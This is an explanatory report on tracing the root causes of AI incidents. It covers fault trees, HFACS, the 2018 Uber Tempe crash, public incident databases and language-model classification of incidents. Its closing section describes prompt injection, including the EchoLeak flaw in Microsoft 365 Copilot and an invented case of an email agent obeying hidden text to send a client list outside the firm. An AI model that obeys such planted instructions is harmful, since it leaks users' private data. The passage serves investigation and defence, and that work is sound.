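# The shortage of data on the root causes of AI incidents and its effect on the choice of safety interventions

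## What a root cause is and how it leads to an intervention

AI systems now drive cars, write and run software, screen job applicants and answer medical questions, and they sometimes cause harm. Journalists, researchers, companies and public bodies have recorded many of these incidents. Most of the records describe what happened and to whom, but few establish why it happened.

That gap matters when choosing a safety measure, because a safety measure acts on a cause. Suppose a hospital chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The error might have come from the model's training, an outdated document the hospital gave the chatbot, or a setting that switched off a warning. Each fault needs a different repair, and repairing one doesn't fix the others.

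Root cause analysis is a structured way to trace an incident back to its underlying causes. Factories, airlines and nuclear plants used it long before anyone applied it to AI, and its vocabulary comes from those industries.

### Incidents and causes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has given governments a common definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) applies the term to any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition includes harm from misuse and from interactions among several AI systems.

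A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately from incidents, as AI hazards, a category that also includes other circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Some databases count near misses as incidents, which makes their totals hard to compare with a count of actual harms.

The OECD definition of an AI incident requires a causal link between the system and the harm, but not an explanation of why the system behaved as it did. An event can therefore count as an AI incident even when nobody knows its root cause.

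The proximate cause of an incident is the last failure before the harm, such as a wrong action by the system. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it alone. A root cause is an underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the incident and would prevent similar ones. An incident may have several root causes, and some safety researchers argue that complex failures never have just one.

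The definition of a root cause contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the incident would not have happened without the condition. Investigators can sometimes test this by rerunning the events with the condition removed. The second is a forecast that removing the condition will prevent similar incidents. This forecast is the justification for an intervention, which is a change to training, system design, deployment, organisation or law intended to prevent incidents or limit their harm.

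### Three ways of working back

The simplest method is the five whys, which Toyota made part of its production system. The analyst asks why the event happened, then why that answer was true, and continues until the answer is something the organisation can change. Five is only a rule of thumb. In the usual factory example, a machine stops because a fuse blew, the fuse blew because a bearing ran dry, the bearing ran dry because the oil pump was worn, and the pump was worn because metal scrap got in through an inlet with no strainer. Replacing the fuse restarts the machine, but fitting a strainer prevents the same failure from recurring. The method traces only one chain of causes, so a second analyst could give a different true answer at any step and reach a different root cause.

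Fault tree analysis traces all the lines of causes that could lead to an unwanted outcome. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used it in 1962 to study the safety of the launch control system for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through the failures that could produce it. Logical gates connect the failures. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

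Take a test car that drives itself while a human operator supervises, and let the top event T be that the car hits a pedestrian. Three protections have to fail together: the driving software (S), the operator (O) and the emergency braking that the manufacturer built into the car (B). Each can fail in more than one way. With two ways apiece, the tree is:

- T = S AND O AND B
- S = the sensors miss the pedestrian (s1) OR the software mispredicts her path (s2)
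- O = the operator is unfit to drive (o1) OR is looking away (o2)
- B = someone has switched the built-in braking off (b1) OR it acts too late (b2)

Multiplying this out gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, of which {s2, o2, b1} is one. Engineers call them minimal cut sets, which *An introduction to fault tree analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic failures that result in the top event. If any one failure is removed from a set, the other two are not enough to cause the top event. If the failures are independent, the probability of a set is the product of the probabilities of its members, so an engineer with good failure data can work out which sets are most worth preventing. Even without data, an engineer can see from the tree that making it impossible to switch off the built-in braking eliminates four of the eight sets.

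Each of the eight sets is a way the collision could happen. Rausand calls the top event "the potential accident", and an engineer can draw the whole tree before the car is ever driven. After a real collision, the tree still works as a list of possibilities to check. But all eight sets lead to the same collision, so an investigator cannot tell from the wreck alone which one occurred and needs other evidence from that night.

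The third method, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), is for failures that involve human error. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann devised it for military aviation to address a problem that users of AI incident databases will recognise. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) reports that human error played a part in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents, but that most reporting systems were not based on any theory of error, which made it laborious to derive interventions from the accident databases.

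Their scheme has four levels, which Transport Canada lists as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In an example from Shappell and Wiegmann (2002), a pilot who fails to scan the instruments commits an unsafe act. The pilot's loss of situational awareness and the crew's poor coordination are preconditions for it. An investigator then asks who supervised the crew and what the organisation had taught, paid for or tolerated. The scheme assumes that accidents resemble one another. *HFACS Reading Assignement*, a Canadian air force tutorial, states that most mishaps have very similar causes, so people who can name those causes can look for them before the next mishap.

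### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was both the developer (the organisation that builds an AI system) and the deployer (the one that puts it to use), so one company held most of the evidence.

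A reader of the next day's news would probably have concluded that little could have been done to prevent the collision. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reported the Tempe police chief's view that a human or a machine would have had difficulty avoiding Herzberg because she had come out of the shadows into the roadway. The operator had told police that it was "like a flash". The car had been doing 38 mph in a 35 mph zone and had not tried to brake. Business Insider noted that investigators had video of the crash, but the public had not seen it. On these facts, the sensible remedies would be better street lighting and stricter enforcement of crosswalks.

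Better questions came soon after the police released the footage. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* raised doubts about the accuracy of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and about how closely Uber monitored its operator. The answers took longer. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's digest of the first official findings, already reports that the car's sensors registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber admitted it did not enable emergency braking while the computer was in control.

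The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the full account twenty months after the crash, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign blame. Uber gave its investigators the recorded sensor data, the software's classifications and planned actions, and video from inside the car. Tempe police obtained the operator's streaming records from the content providers.

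The software had detected Herzberg in time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. For about the next four seconds, the classification kept switching among vehicle, bicycle and "other". With every switch, the software discarded the history of her positions and, without it, treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as trying to cross the road.

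At 1.2 seconds the software placed her in the car's path. Avoiding her would by then have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, and for such cases Uber had programmed a one-second delay, during which the system held back from braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake violently for nothing. The operator got no alert during that second. When it had passed, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its design ruled out maximum braking merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown, with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at 39 mph. (The speed limit was 45, not 35.)

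The operator was watching a television show that her phone had been streaming for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where the phone lay. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second to go. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicate with the system, but the tablet's data contained no such interaction. Street lighting was good enough to see by, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

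Her distraction was flagrant, but the NTSB also treated it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they monitor a machine that seldom fails. People get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber's own decisions and practices belong to the upper levels of HFACS, supervision and organisation, above the unsafe act of looking at a phone. Uber had arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for how the brakes should handle conflicting commands. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two operators per car to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and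 February 2018 its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

None of this appeared in the first day's news, and hardly any of it could have, because the information was in Uber's logs, personnel records and design documents.

### From the findings to the changes

In the fault tree, the Tempe collision corresponds to the set {s2, o2, b1}: the software mispredicted the pedestrian's path, the operator was looking away and the built-in braking was off. The investigation also had to rule out the other branches. The driving system had reported no sensor failures, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect and no sign that fatigue or drugs had affected the operator. The evidence on drugs is weaker than the rest because nobody took a blood sample and the finding relies on a police specialist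 who examined the operator at the scene.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause", its term for something close to a proximate cause as defined above. As contributing factors it named Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An employer that addressed only the probable cause would have replaced the operator, and the new operator would still have sat alone in the car with a phone in reach.

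| What the investigation established | Change or recommendation that answers it |
|---|---|
| Software discarded an object's history at each reclassification and did not expect crossings away from a crosswalk | Uber's software now keeps the history and treats such a crossing as a possible goal |
| One-second delay before emergency braking, and no hard braking merely to reduce an impact | Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact |
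| Volvo's warning and braking systems switched off | Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on |
| A lone, distracted operator whom nobody checked | Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera that raises an alert when the driver looks away |
| No safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager | Uber created a safety department; NTSB recommended that it complete a safety management system |
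| No review by Arizona before testing | NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications, with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate them; it asked the association of state vehicle administrators to urge the same on other states |
| Federal safety self-assessments voluntary and unevaluated | NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require and evaluate them |

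Uber had made its technical repairs before the NTSB finished its investigation, so only one of the six recommendations is addressed to the company. The other five are addressed to public authorities and their association. The median beside the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, and the city of Tempe replaced it with rocks.

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. It is good for the disabled braking. Volvo simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. That simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. No comparable evidence exists for safety culture,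 although it is the nearest thing in the findings to a root cause. A simulation can't show what would have happened that evening if the company had been better managed, so the case for that row rests on the judgement of experienced investigators.

The Tempe case included every step from a failure to a safer system: event, record, evidence, cause, intervention, and a check that the intervention worked. A police statement and some news stories were enough to create a record. Finding the cause required the logs, the video, the phone data, and an agency with the authority to obtain them. The interventions were then based on that cause.

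Even in this case, the weakest part is the check on whether the changes worked. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a single event that its engineers already knew in detail. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A false alarm is much less dangerous at that speed than at the 45 mph for which Uber had designed the delay.

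## What public incident databases record about causes

By the morning after the Tempe collision, the press had published the date, the place, the company, the victim and the fact that the car was driving itself, which is all a database of AI incidents needs for an entry. The findings about the discarded position history and the disabled brakes came twenty months later. Few AI incidents get a later account of their causes, so the public databases consist mostly of initial reports.

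### Where the entries come from

An incident database is a public collection of AI incident records. Editors or software compile it, mostly from news reports and submissions. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies were repeating the same mistakes with AI and had no shared record to learn from. He took the idea for the database from aviation and nuclear power, where companies systematically record their failures.

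Anyone can submit a published report, such as a news story or a legal complaint, to the AI Incident Database. Editors check that it describes a specific event in which an AI system played a part, write a short summary, and attach later reports of the same event to the same entry. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 657 incidents there in May 2024. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the total has since grown to about 1,600. It includes near misses, so it is larger than the number of incidents as the OECD defines them. Very few people contribute most of the incidents. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902, according to the database's leaderboard.

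The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also reviews and publishes submissions from the public. Agarwal and Nene found 905 entries in it in May 2024. Its scope is wider because it includes controversies and events that could have caused harm. One entry concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its Firefly image generator. Whether that use counts as an incident depends on the definition.

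The OECD runs a third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news articles into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model then generates each event's details, including a title, a summary, the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the country. When articles about the same event point to different classifications, the monitor uses the most common one. For example, it records an event as a hazard if two articles are about a hazard and one is about an incident.

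The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort the incidents by type of risk, severity and other features.

| Database | Raw material | Closest thing to a cause in an entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports that anyone may submit | Free-text description; labels for technical failures on some incidents |
| AIAAIC repository | Media coverage and public submissions | Free-text description; a field for "issues" |
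| OECD monitor | News articles | Summary by a language model |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Reports in the AI Incident Database | Who or what acted, whether on purpose, and when; a language model's list of possible causes |

### What the fields leave out

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), revised on 1 October 2026, lists eight fields for an incident: title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed or nearly harmed parties, implicated systems and an optional editor's note. None is for the cause. An editor who knows the cause can put it in the description, but that is usually a single paragraph of about 500 characters, which also has to cover what happened, the part AI played, who was harmed and any immediate response.

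Incident 30 in the AI Incident Database covers the poor performance of Tesla's factory robots and has 28 reports attached. Its description includes the Model 3 production target, the shortfall of 500 cars a week and the fact that workers borrowed from Panasonic helped assemble batteries by hand, but not why the robots performed poorly.

Editors apply one causal test before they accept an event. They reject it if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The Tempe collision passes easily. But the test treats the system as a single unit, whereas a root cause is a condition inside the system or around it. All eight combinations of failures in the fault tree for Tempe would pass, so the test does not narrow them down.

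Atherton and McGregor tell editors that the database records publicly documented allegations and doesn't rule on every factual claim, and that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean anyone has proved a technical defect. An entry can still lead a reader to the cause, because editors store the full text of each report and can attach responses to an incident, including investigations. The Tempe entry, for example, could include the NTSB's full report. But researchers can't filter the database for, say, every incident in which a company had switched off a backup system. They would have to read the attached reports one by one and hope that a journalist had found out.

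The missing field also makes it hard to tell whether a failure has recurred. The database classes a new incident as a variant of an old one if it involves the same system, similar harms and "substantially similar causative factors". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of applying this to car crashes. A Tesla that brakes suddenly on a highway and a Tesla that mistakes the moon for a traffic light have different faults, but reports of such events often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart, and journalists and regulators group them together. One entry covers a federal inquiry into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. An editor working from press reports can't tell whether those accidents had the same cause.

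Merging the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC would put more incidents in one place but add no information about why any of them happened. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to each database, then compared the columns in the public data. Only six matched: the identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC also has columns for the country, sector, technology and purpose, while the AI Incident Database has one for the people harmed. Agarwal and Nene concluded that neither database has enough detailed fields to identify an incident's causes, context and impact.

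*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) uses two terms from biology to explain why this kind of record is so hard to learn from. The phenotype of an incident is what an observer can see, such as a car hitting a pedestrian at night. Its genotype is the set of underlying factors, such as software that discards an object's history. Incidents that look identical can have different underlying factors, and one underlying fault can produce incidents that look nothing alike, so sorting incidents by appearance groups the wrong ones together.

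A comparison of the categories in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a third collection, *Where in the World is AI?*, found plenty of information on sector and location but little on causes, impacts or responses. The most it found on the cause of harm was information such as the probable level of intent.

Turri and Dzombak want databases to record more observable features, in finer detail. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds over a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. Its categories also describe observable features, but are thorough enough for analysts to work towards the underlying factors. For AI, Turri and Dzombak suggest recording a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, possibly its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and every change to the data and every retraining.

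AI failures have so far tended to be specific to a system and its setting, so a cause established for one incident is less likely to explain the next. Aviation largely avoids this problem because many aircraft use the same physical parts, so a finding about a faulty part applies to all of them. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still listed getting from observable characteristics to causes as a challenge.

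### Goals, methods and failures

One scheme in the AI Incident Database does deal with causes. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, usually shortened to GMF, to classify the technical reasons for a failure using only public reports. An annotator who applies it works through three questions:

- What was the system for? This is the goal, for instance recognising faces.
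- How did it work? This is the method, for instance a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.
- What went wrong technically? This is the failure, for instance a distributional bias, meaning that the training data did not reflect the cases the system would meet.

The order matters because each answer narrows the possibilities for the next. A system that recognises faces is likely to use one of a fairly small set of methods, and each method fails in characteristic ways. So an engineer who knows the system's goal and can guess its method can name plausible failures even when no report mentions any.

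Annotators mark every answer about an incident's causes as "known" or "potential" so that readers don't mistake guesses for facts. They also store the passage of the report they relied on and their reasons for the label. Later editors can check the reasoning and upgrade a "potential" label if better evidence comes out, or downgrade a label that no longer holds.

An annotator applying GMF to the Tempe crash on 19 March 2018 could have entered autonomous driving as a known goal. The annotator would have had to guess part of the method and label every technical failure "potential", including the sensors missing the pedestrian and the software misjudging her path. After the NTSB's report, the annotator could change the misjudged path to "known" and remove the sensor fault. The entry would then be right about the software, but because GMF covers only technical causes, it would have no obvious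 place for the operator watching television, the company's lack of a safety plan or the state's lack of any review.

The same limit excludes some classes of incident. When someone uses a deepfake tool to swindle a victim, the tool may have worked perfectly. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that GMF doesn't suit such cases, or social harms without a technical failing, and that the database's contributors were still discussing how to handle other kinds of cause. In an older edition of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the language model had tagged 51 per cent of the reported incidents as intentional, which suggests that GMF may not suit a large part of the database.

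Causes are also harder to record when an incident lasts for years, because the developer may have replaced the model or its safeguards several times, and each version may have failed in its own way. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. Categories also become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer.

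When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, only about a quarter of the incidents in the database (188 of more than 750) had GMF labels. The database has roughly doubled since then, so the share is now smaller unless annotators have kept pace. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the taxonomies the database hosts covers every incident.

Paeth and colleagues don't break the 188 down into "known" and "potential", so in 2024 the scheme could have identified a known technical failure in at most 188 incidents, and probably in far fewer. Even a "known" classification is based on limited evidence, because it relies on what journalists, litigants and companies have chosen to make public.

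### Unavailable and unattainable facts

Paeth and colleagues, most of whom have worked on the database or its taxonomies, think fuller reports would solve only part of the problem. They distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. An unavailable fact exists somewhere, usually inside a company, but the editor can't get it. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would fill this gap by contributing their own records, but after eight years he concedes that the network he envisioned has not formed.

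An unattainable fact is one that nobody can supply, even under compulsory reporting. The company may never have logged the system's inputs and outputs, or someone may have destroyed the log. A customer may have altered the product or connected it to other software, so the developer doesn't know the exact configuration that failed.

Paeth and colleagues argue that causation can be impossible to establish, because it depends on what would have happened had the system behaved differently. This is true of many incidents, but not all. Volvo could simulate the Tempe collision with its own braking system switched on, because the investigation had preserved enough detail about the pedestrian's path. Some everyday systems are even easier to test. If a translation service turns a neutral sentence into a sexist one, anyone can enter the original sentence again and change one word at a time. This shows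 which inputs trigger the fault, but not what in the training produced it.

They advise recording the uncertainty openly and carrying on, as people who report aviation and cybersecurity incidents do. The database does this for causes mainly by labeling them "known" or "potential."

### Having a language model propose the causes

Labelling incidents by hand takes time and experts, and the database is short of both. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (2024), systems engineer Simon Mylius proposed using language models to label incidents instead, and demonstrated the idea on incident reports. Mylius did this work as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment.

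A language model reads a set of incident reports and infers a list of potential causes for each incident, using methods of root cause analysis that engineers already apply in other fields. Sidhu and colleagues describe the demonstration as fault tree analysis. Mylius wanted to pool these lists across many past incidents, and perhaps imagined future ones, to see which causes recur and which safety measures deserve priority, on the condition that users take account of what the approach can and can't do.

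A language model can read a thousand incident reports in a day, while an investigation such as the NTSB's takes months of expert work and requires the company's cooperation. If the model's candidate causes were even roughly right, pooling them would give regulators and developers a ranking of causes by frequency, which no database currently offers.

Mylius then built a less ambitious tool, which became the MIT AI Incident Tracker. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how it worked in April 2025. For each incident, the tool sent two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. One asked the model to summarise the reports, list the harms and classify the risk. The other asked it to score the severity of those harms without seeing the commentary in the original articles, because that commentary had led to mistakes. The tool also stored a short justification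 for every decision and a rating of how well the reports supported it.

The classification includes a "causal taxonomy" from MIT's repository of AI risks. The taxonomy has three fields: the entity (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after it, or other). These fields help separate fraud from malfunction but, despite the taxonomy's name, record almost nothing about root causes. All eight combinations in the Tempe fault tree involve the same mix of software, operator and brakes, so they would very probably have the same three values.

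The tracker began listing candidate causes again in June 2025. According to its own notes, *Incident Tracker* (2025), each incident now has a fishbone diagram, with the incident at the head and possible causes branching off the spine by category. The update also added lists of ambiguities and alternative interpretations, to help people spot analyses that need review, and a field for the system's main goal, adapted from GMF. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page for individual incidents accurately describes the result as "a list of possible causes identified by the model". A fishbone diagram is a weaker claim about causes than a fault tree, because it has no gates to show how they combine.

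### How well the model reads

The most careful check of the tracker so far is a pilot study reported in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports of ten incidents and classified them. They then settled their differences, and the researchers compared their agreed answers with those of eight language models. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers had initially matched each other. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best models, was also the most consistent, giving the same classification on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time on average.

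This result is encouraging for a sorting tool, but the test covered only thirty judgements, three causal fields for each of ten incidents. The comparison is also a little lenient. When two reviewers disagree and then settle on one of their two answers, each of them will match the joint answer at least as often as they matched each other. A model that beats the reviewers' agreement with each other may therefore still match the joint answer less often than a single reviewer does. People also find some of these judgements hard. The reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

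For root causes, the pilot's design matters more than its size. The researchers told the reviewers to rely only on the reports and ignore anything else they knew about the incidents, so people and models used the same text. Their agreement shows that the models can classify a report much as an expert does, but not that either has the cause right, because nobody compared the answers with the findings of an investigation. The pilot tested five classifications but not the list of possible causes, which is the part of the tracker closest to root cause analysis.

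Other work on extracting facts from text also reports high scores. *FAIL* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to find news about software failures, group articles on the same event and extract the details. It scored 90 per cent for finding relevant articles on the F1 measure, which falls if the system misses relevant articles or includes irrelevant ones. It extracted 90 per cent of the facts about the failures. The researchers then ran it on 137,427 articles from 2010 to 2022, and it identified 2,457 distinct failures from 4,184 of them. They found that similar failures often recurred, both within and between organisations.

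A study of causes should look for recurrence. But the 90 per cent figure measures only how well the system collects facts about a failure from news coverage, not whether the journalist had all the facts. With an average of 1.7 articles per failure, often only one journalist will have covered it.

Models seem to extract causes less accurately than events, even from better material. *Sounding Right vs Being Right*, a blog post by the software vendor myosh, describes a study of Swiss healthcare incident reports. The Gemma-2 language model extracted the events with about 92 per cent accuracy but did worse when it had to explain why an incident happened. The post summarises other people's research, so the figure deserves some caution, but the drop is to be expected. An event is stated in the text, whereas its cause may be spread over several sentences or only hinted at. If the writer never knew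 the cause, the model has to infer it.

### What a model can infer from a news story

Take the police chief's first account of Tempe, in which a pedestrian came out of the shadows and the car didn't brake. Let A be the possibility that the sensors missed her and B the possibility that the software mispredicted her path. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once someone has read the report, r:

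P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [P(r | A) / P(r | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The odds of A over B after reading the report are the odds before reading multiplied by a ratio that measures how much better the report fits A than B. That ratio is close to 1 here because the car would have failed to brake in either case, so the report barely changes the odds. If a model names sensor failure as the more likely cause, its answer comes from prior assumptions about such crashes rather than from this report.

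Relying on a general assumption about causes may be harmless for a single incident, and the assumption may be sound, but it becomes a problem when results are pooled. Suppose a model starts with a 75 per cent probability that a sensor fault caused any given crash of this sort, and is given a hundred reports as uninformative as the one from Tempe. It will rank sensor faults first in all hundred cases, or, if it gives probabilities instead, they will average 75 per cent. Both results would be the same if the true share were 25 per cent. A table of causes compiled this way looks like evidence from a hundred incidents but only reflects the model's starting assumption.

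Most real reports contain some information, and a few contain a great deal. A news story about a chatbot may reproduce the whole conversation, and a lawsuit may quote internal emails. In those cases the ratio moves away from 1 and the model's ranking is informative. The quality of the pooled table depends on the share of incidents with such detailed reports, so the tracker's ratings of how well the reports support each analysis are useful. Even a table of correct causes would need careful reading. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) cautions that raw incident counts combine how often systems do harm with how widely people use them and how readily people report the harm.

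A report can also make the wrong causes seem more likely. The first news reports about the Tempe crash were misleading about the visibility and wrong about the speed limit. A model that reasoned correctly from them would have ranked poor visibility and speeding among the most likely causes.

The language model might well have listed the right causes further down. Anyone who knows how such test cars work could suggest an inattentive operator or a disabled braking system without reading the news, and a language model has been trained on a lot of engineering text. Suggesting possible causes is the most defensible use of Mylius's idea, because an investigator can use the list to decide what to ask the company, such as whether the built-in braking was on and where the operator was looking. Engineers who build such tools for their own industry propose a similar division of labour in *Facilitating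 Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026). Their language model suggests additions to a fault tree, but they consider it essential that a human analyst still drives the analysis. They present this as a judgement about good practice, not as an experimental result.

Researchers could use incidents with finished investigations to test how far the inference can be trusted. They would give the model only the reports that were public before the investigators published, have it rank the possible causes, and compare its ranking with the findings. They would also need to compare it with a ranking from a model given only the type of incident, to find out whether the reports had added anything. The test needs investigations that ended after the model's training cutoff. The NTSB's conclusions about Tempe, for example, have been online since 2019, so a language model that named the disabled automatic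 braking might be repeating them from its training data.

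## What evidence would establish the cause

The company that built an AI system, or the one that used it, usually holds the records that could distinguish between possible causes of an incident. If the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code environment, the software that runs it can store every page the agent read, every command it issued and the text it generated before each decision.

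*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records an investigator needs to establish each kind of cause. Its framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, as HFACS does, and sorts those causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs, passes its commands to tools and filters inputs and outputs). One faulty system factor can produce a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

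Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available on a particular occasion. For example, a customer-service agent may give good advice until a limit on database requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders, after which it gives generic advice.

Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job, misunderstand what a subscription is and bill each subscriber only once, choose to build its own card form when a safer one exists, or leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. A cognitive error is usually the proximate cause of an incident, and the root causes are among the system and contextual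 factors that led to the error.

The evidence also comes in three kinds. An activity log is the stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use, and ideally covers the filters and other scaffolding as well as the model. System documentation and access means the training records, the change log for each version, the exact settings and, in serious cases, the model itself. Tool information covers each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after the agent used it. Some records are evidence about only one kind of cause, such as a change log for system factors or a user's prompt for context. The model's reasoning text and actions are the most valuable part of the log because they are evidence about all three kinds of cause.

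### A leaked client list

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses EchoLeak as its worked example, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway.

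A simpler, invented case shows what an investigator would look for. An employee asks an email agent to summarise the morning's messages. One message contains invisible text telling the agent to send the firm's client list to an outside address. The agent sends the list, then delivers the summary.

| Candidate cause | Record that would confirm or exclude it | Intervention it would call for |
|---|---|---|
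| The request was loose enough to cover sending files | The employee's prompt | Have the agent ask before it acts on an unclear request |
| An email contained hidden instructions | The full text that the model received, with the source of each passage | Strip invisible text and hold back mail from unknown senders |
| A tool's description contained hidden instructions | The description and version of each tool at the time | Remove the tool and vet descriptions before installation |
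| The agent could send files outside the firm without approval | Permission settings on the day | Narrow the permissions or require a person's approval |
| The filter for malicious text missed the instructions or was off | The filter's own inputs, outputs, settings and change log | Repair the filter or switch it back on |
| The system prompt had no rule about commands found in messages | The system prompt in force on the day | Add the rule |
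| Training had not taught the model to rank the user's instructions above text it reads | Training records, and tests of the same version on many other injections | Retrain the model to rank sources of instructions |
| The model mistook the hidden text for the employee's request, or recognised it and obeyed | Reasoning text, checked by rerunning the task | Mark outside text clearly, or train the model to refuse |

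A good log would rule out some rows within an hour. If the employee's prompt asked only for a summary, that rules out the first row, and if no tool description mentioned the client list, that rules out the third. Several of the other explanations could be true together, because the leak required the instruction to reach the model, the model to comply and the tool to send the file.

For most rows, though, the record confirms only that a condition was present. That is enough for the permissions, since an agent that can't send files outside the firm can't leak the list that way. But reading the system prompt can show only that the rule is missing, not whether it would have stopped the agent.

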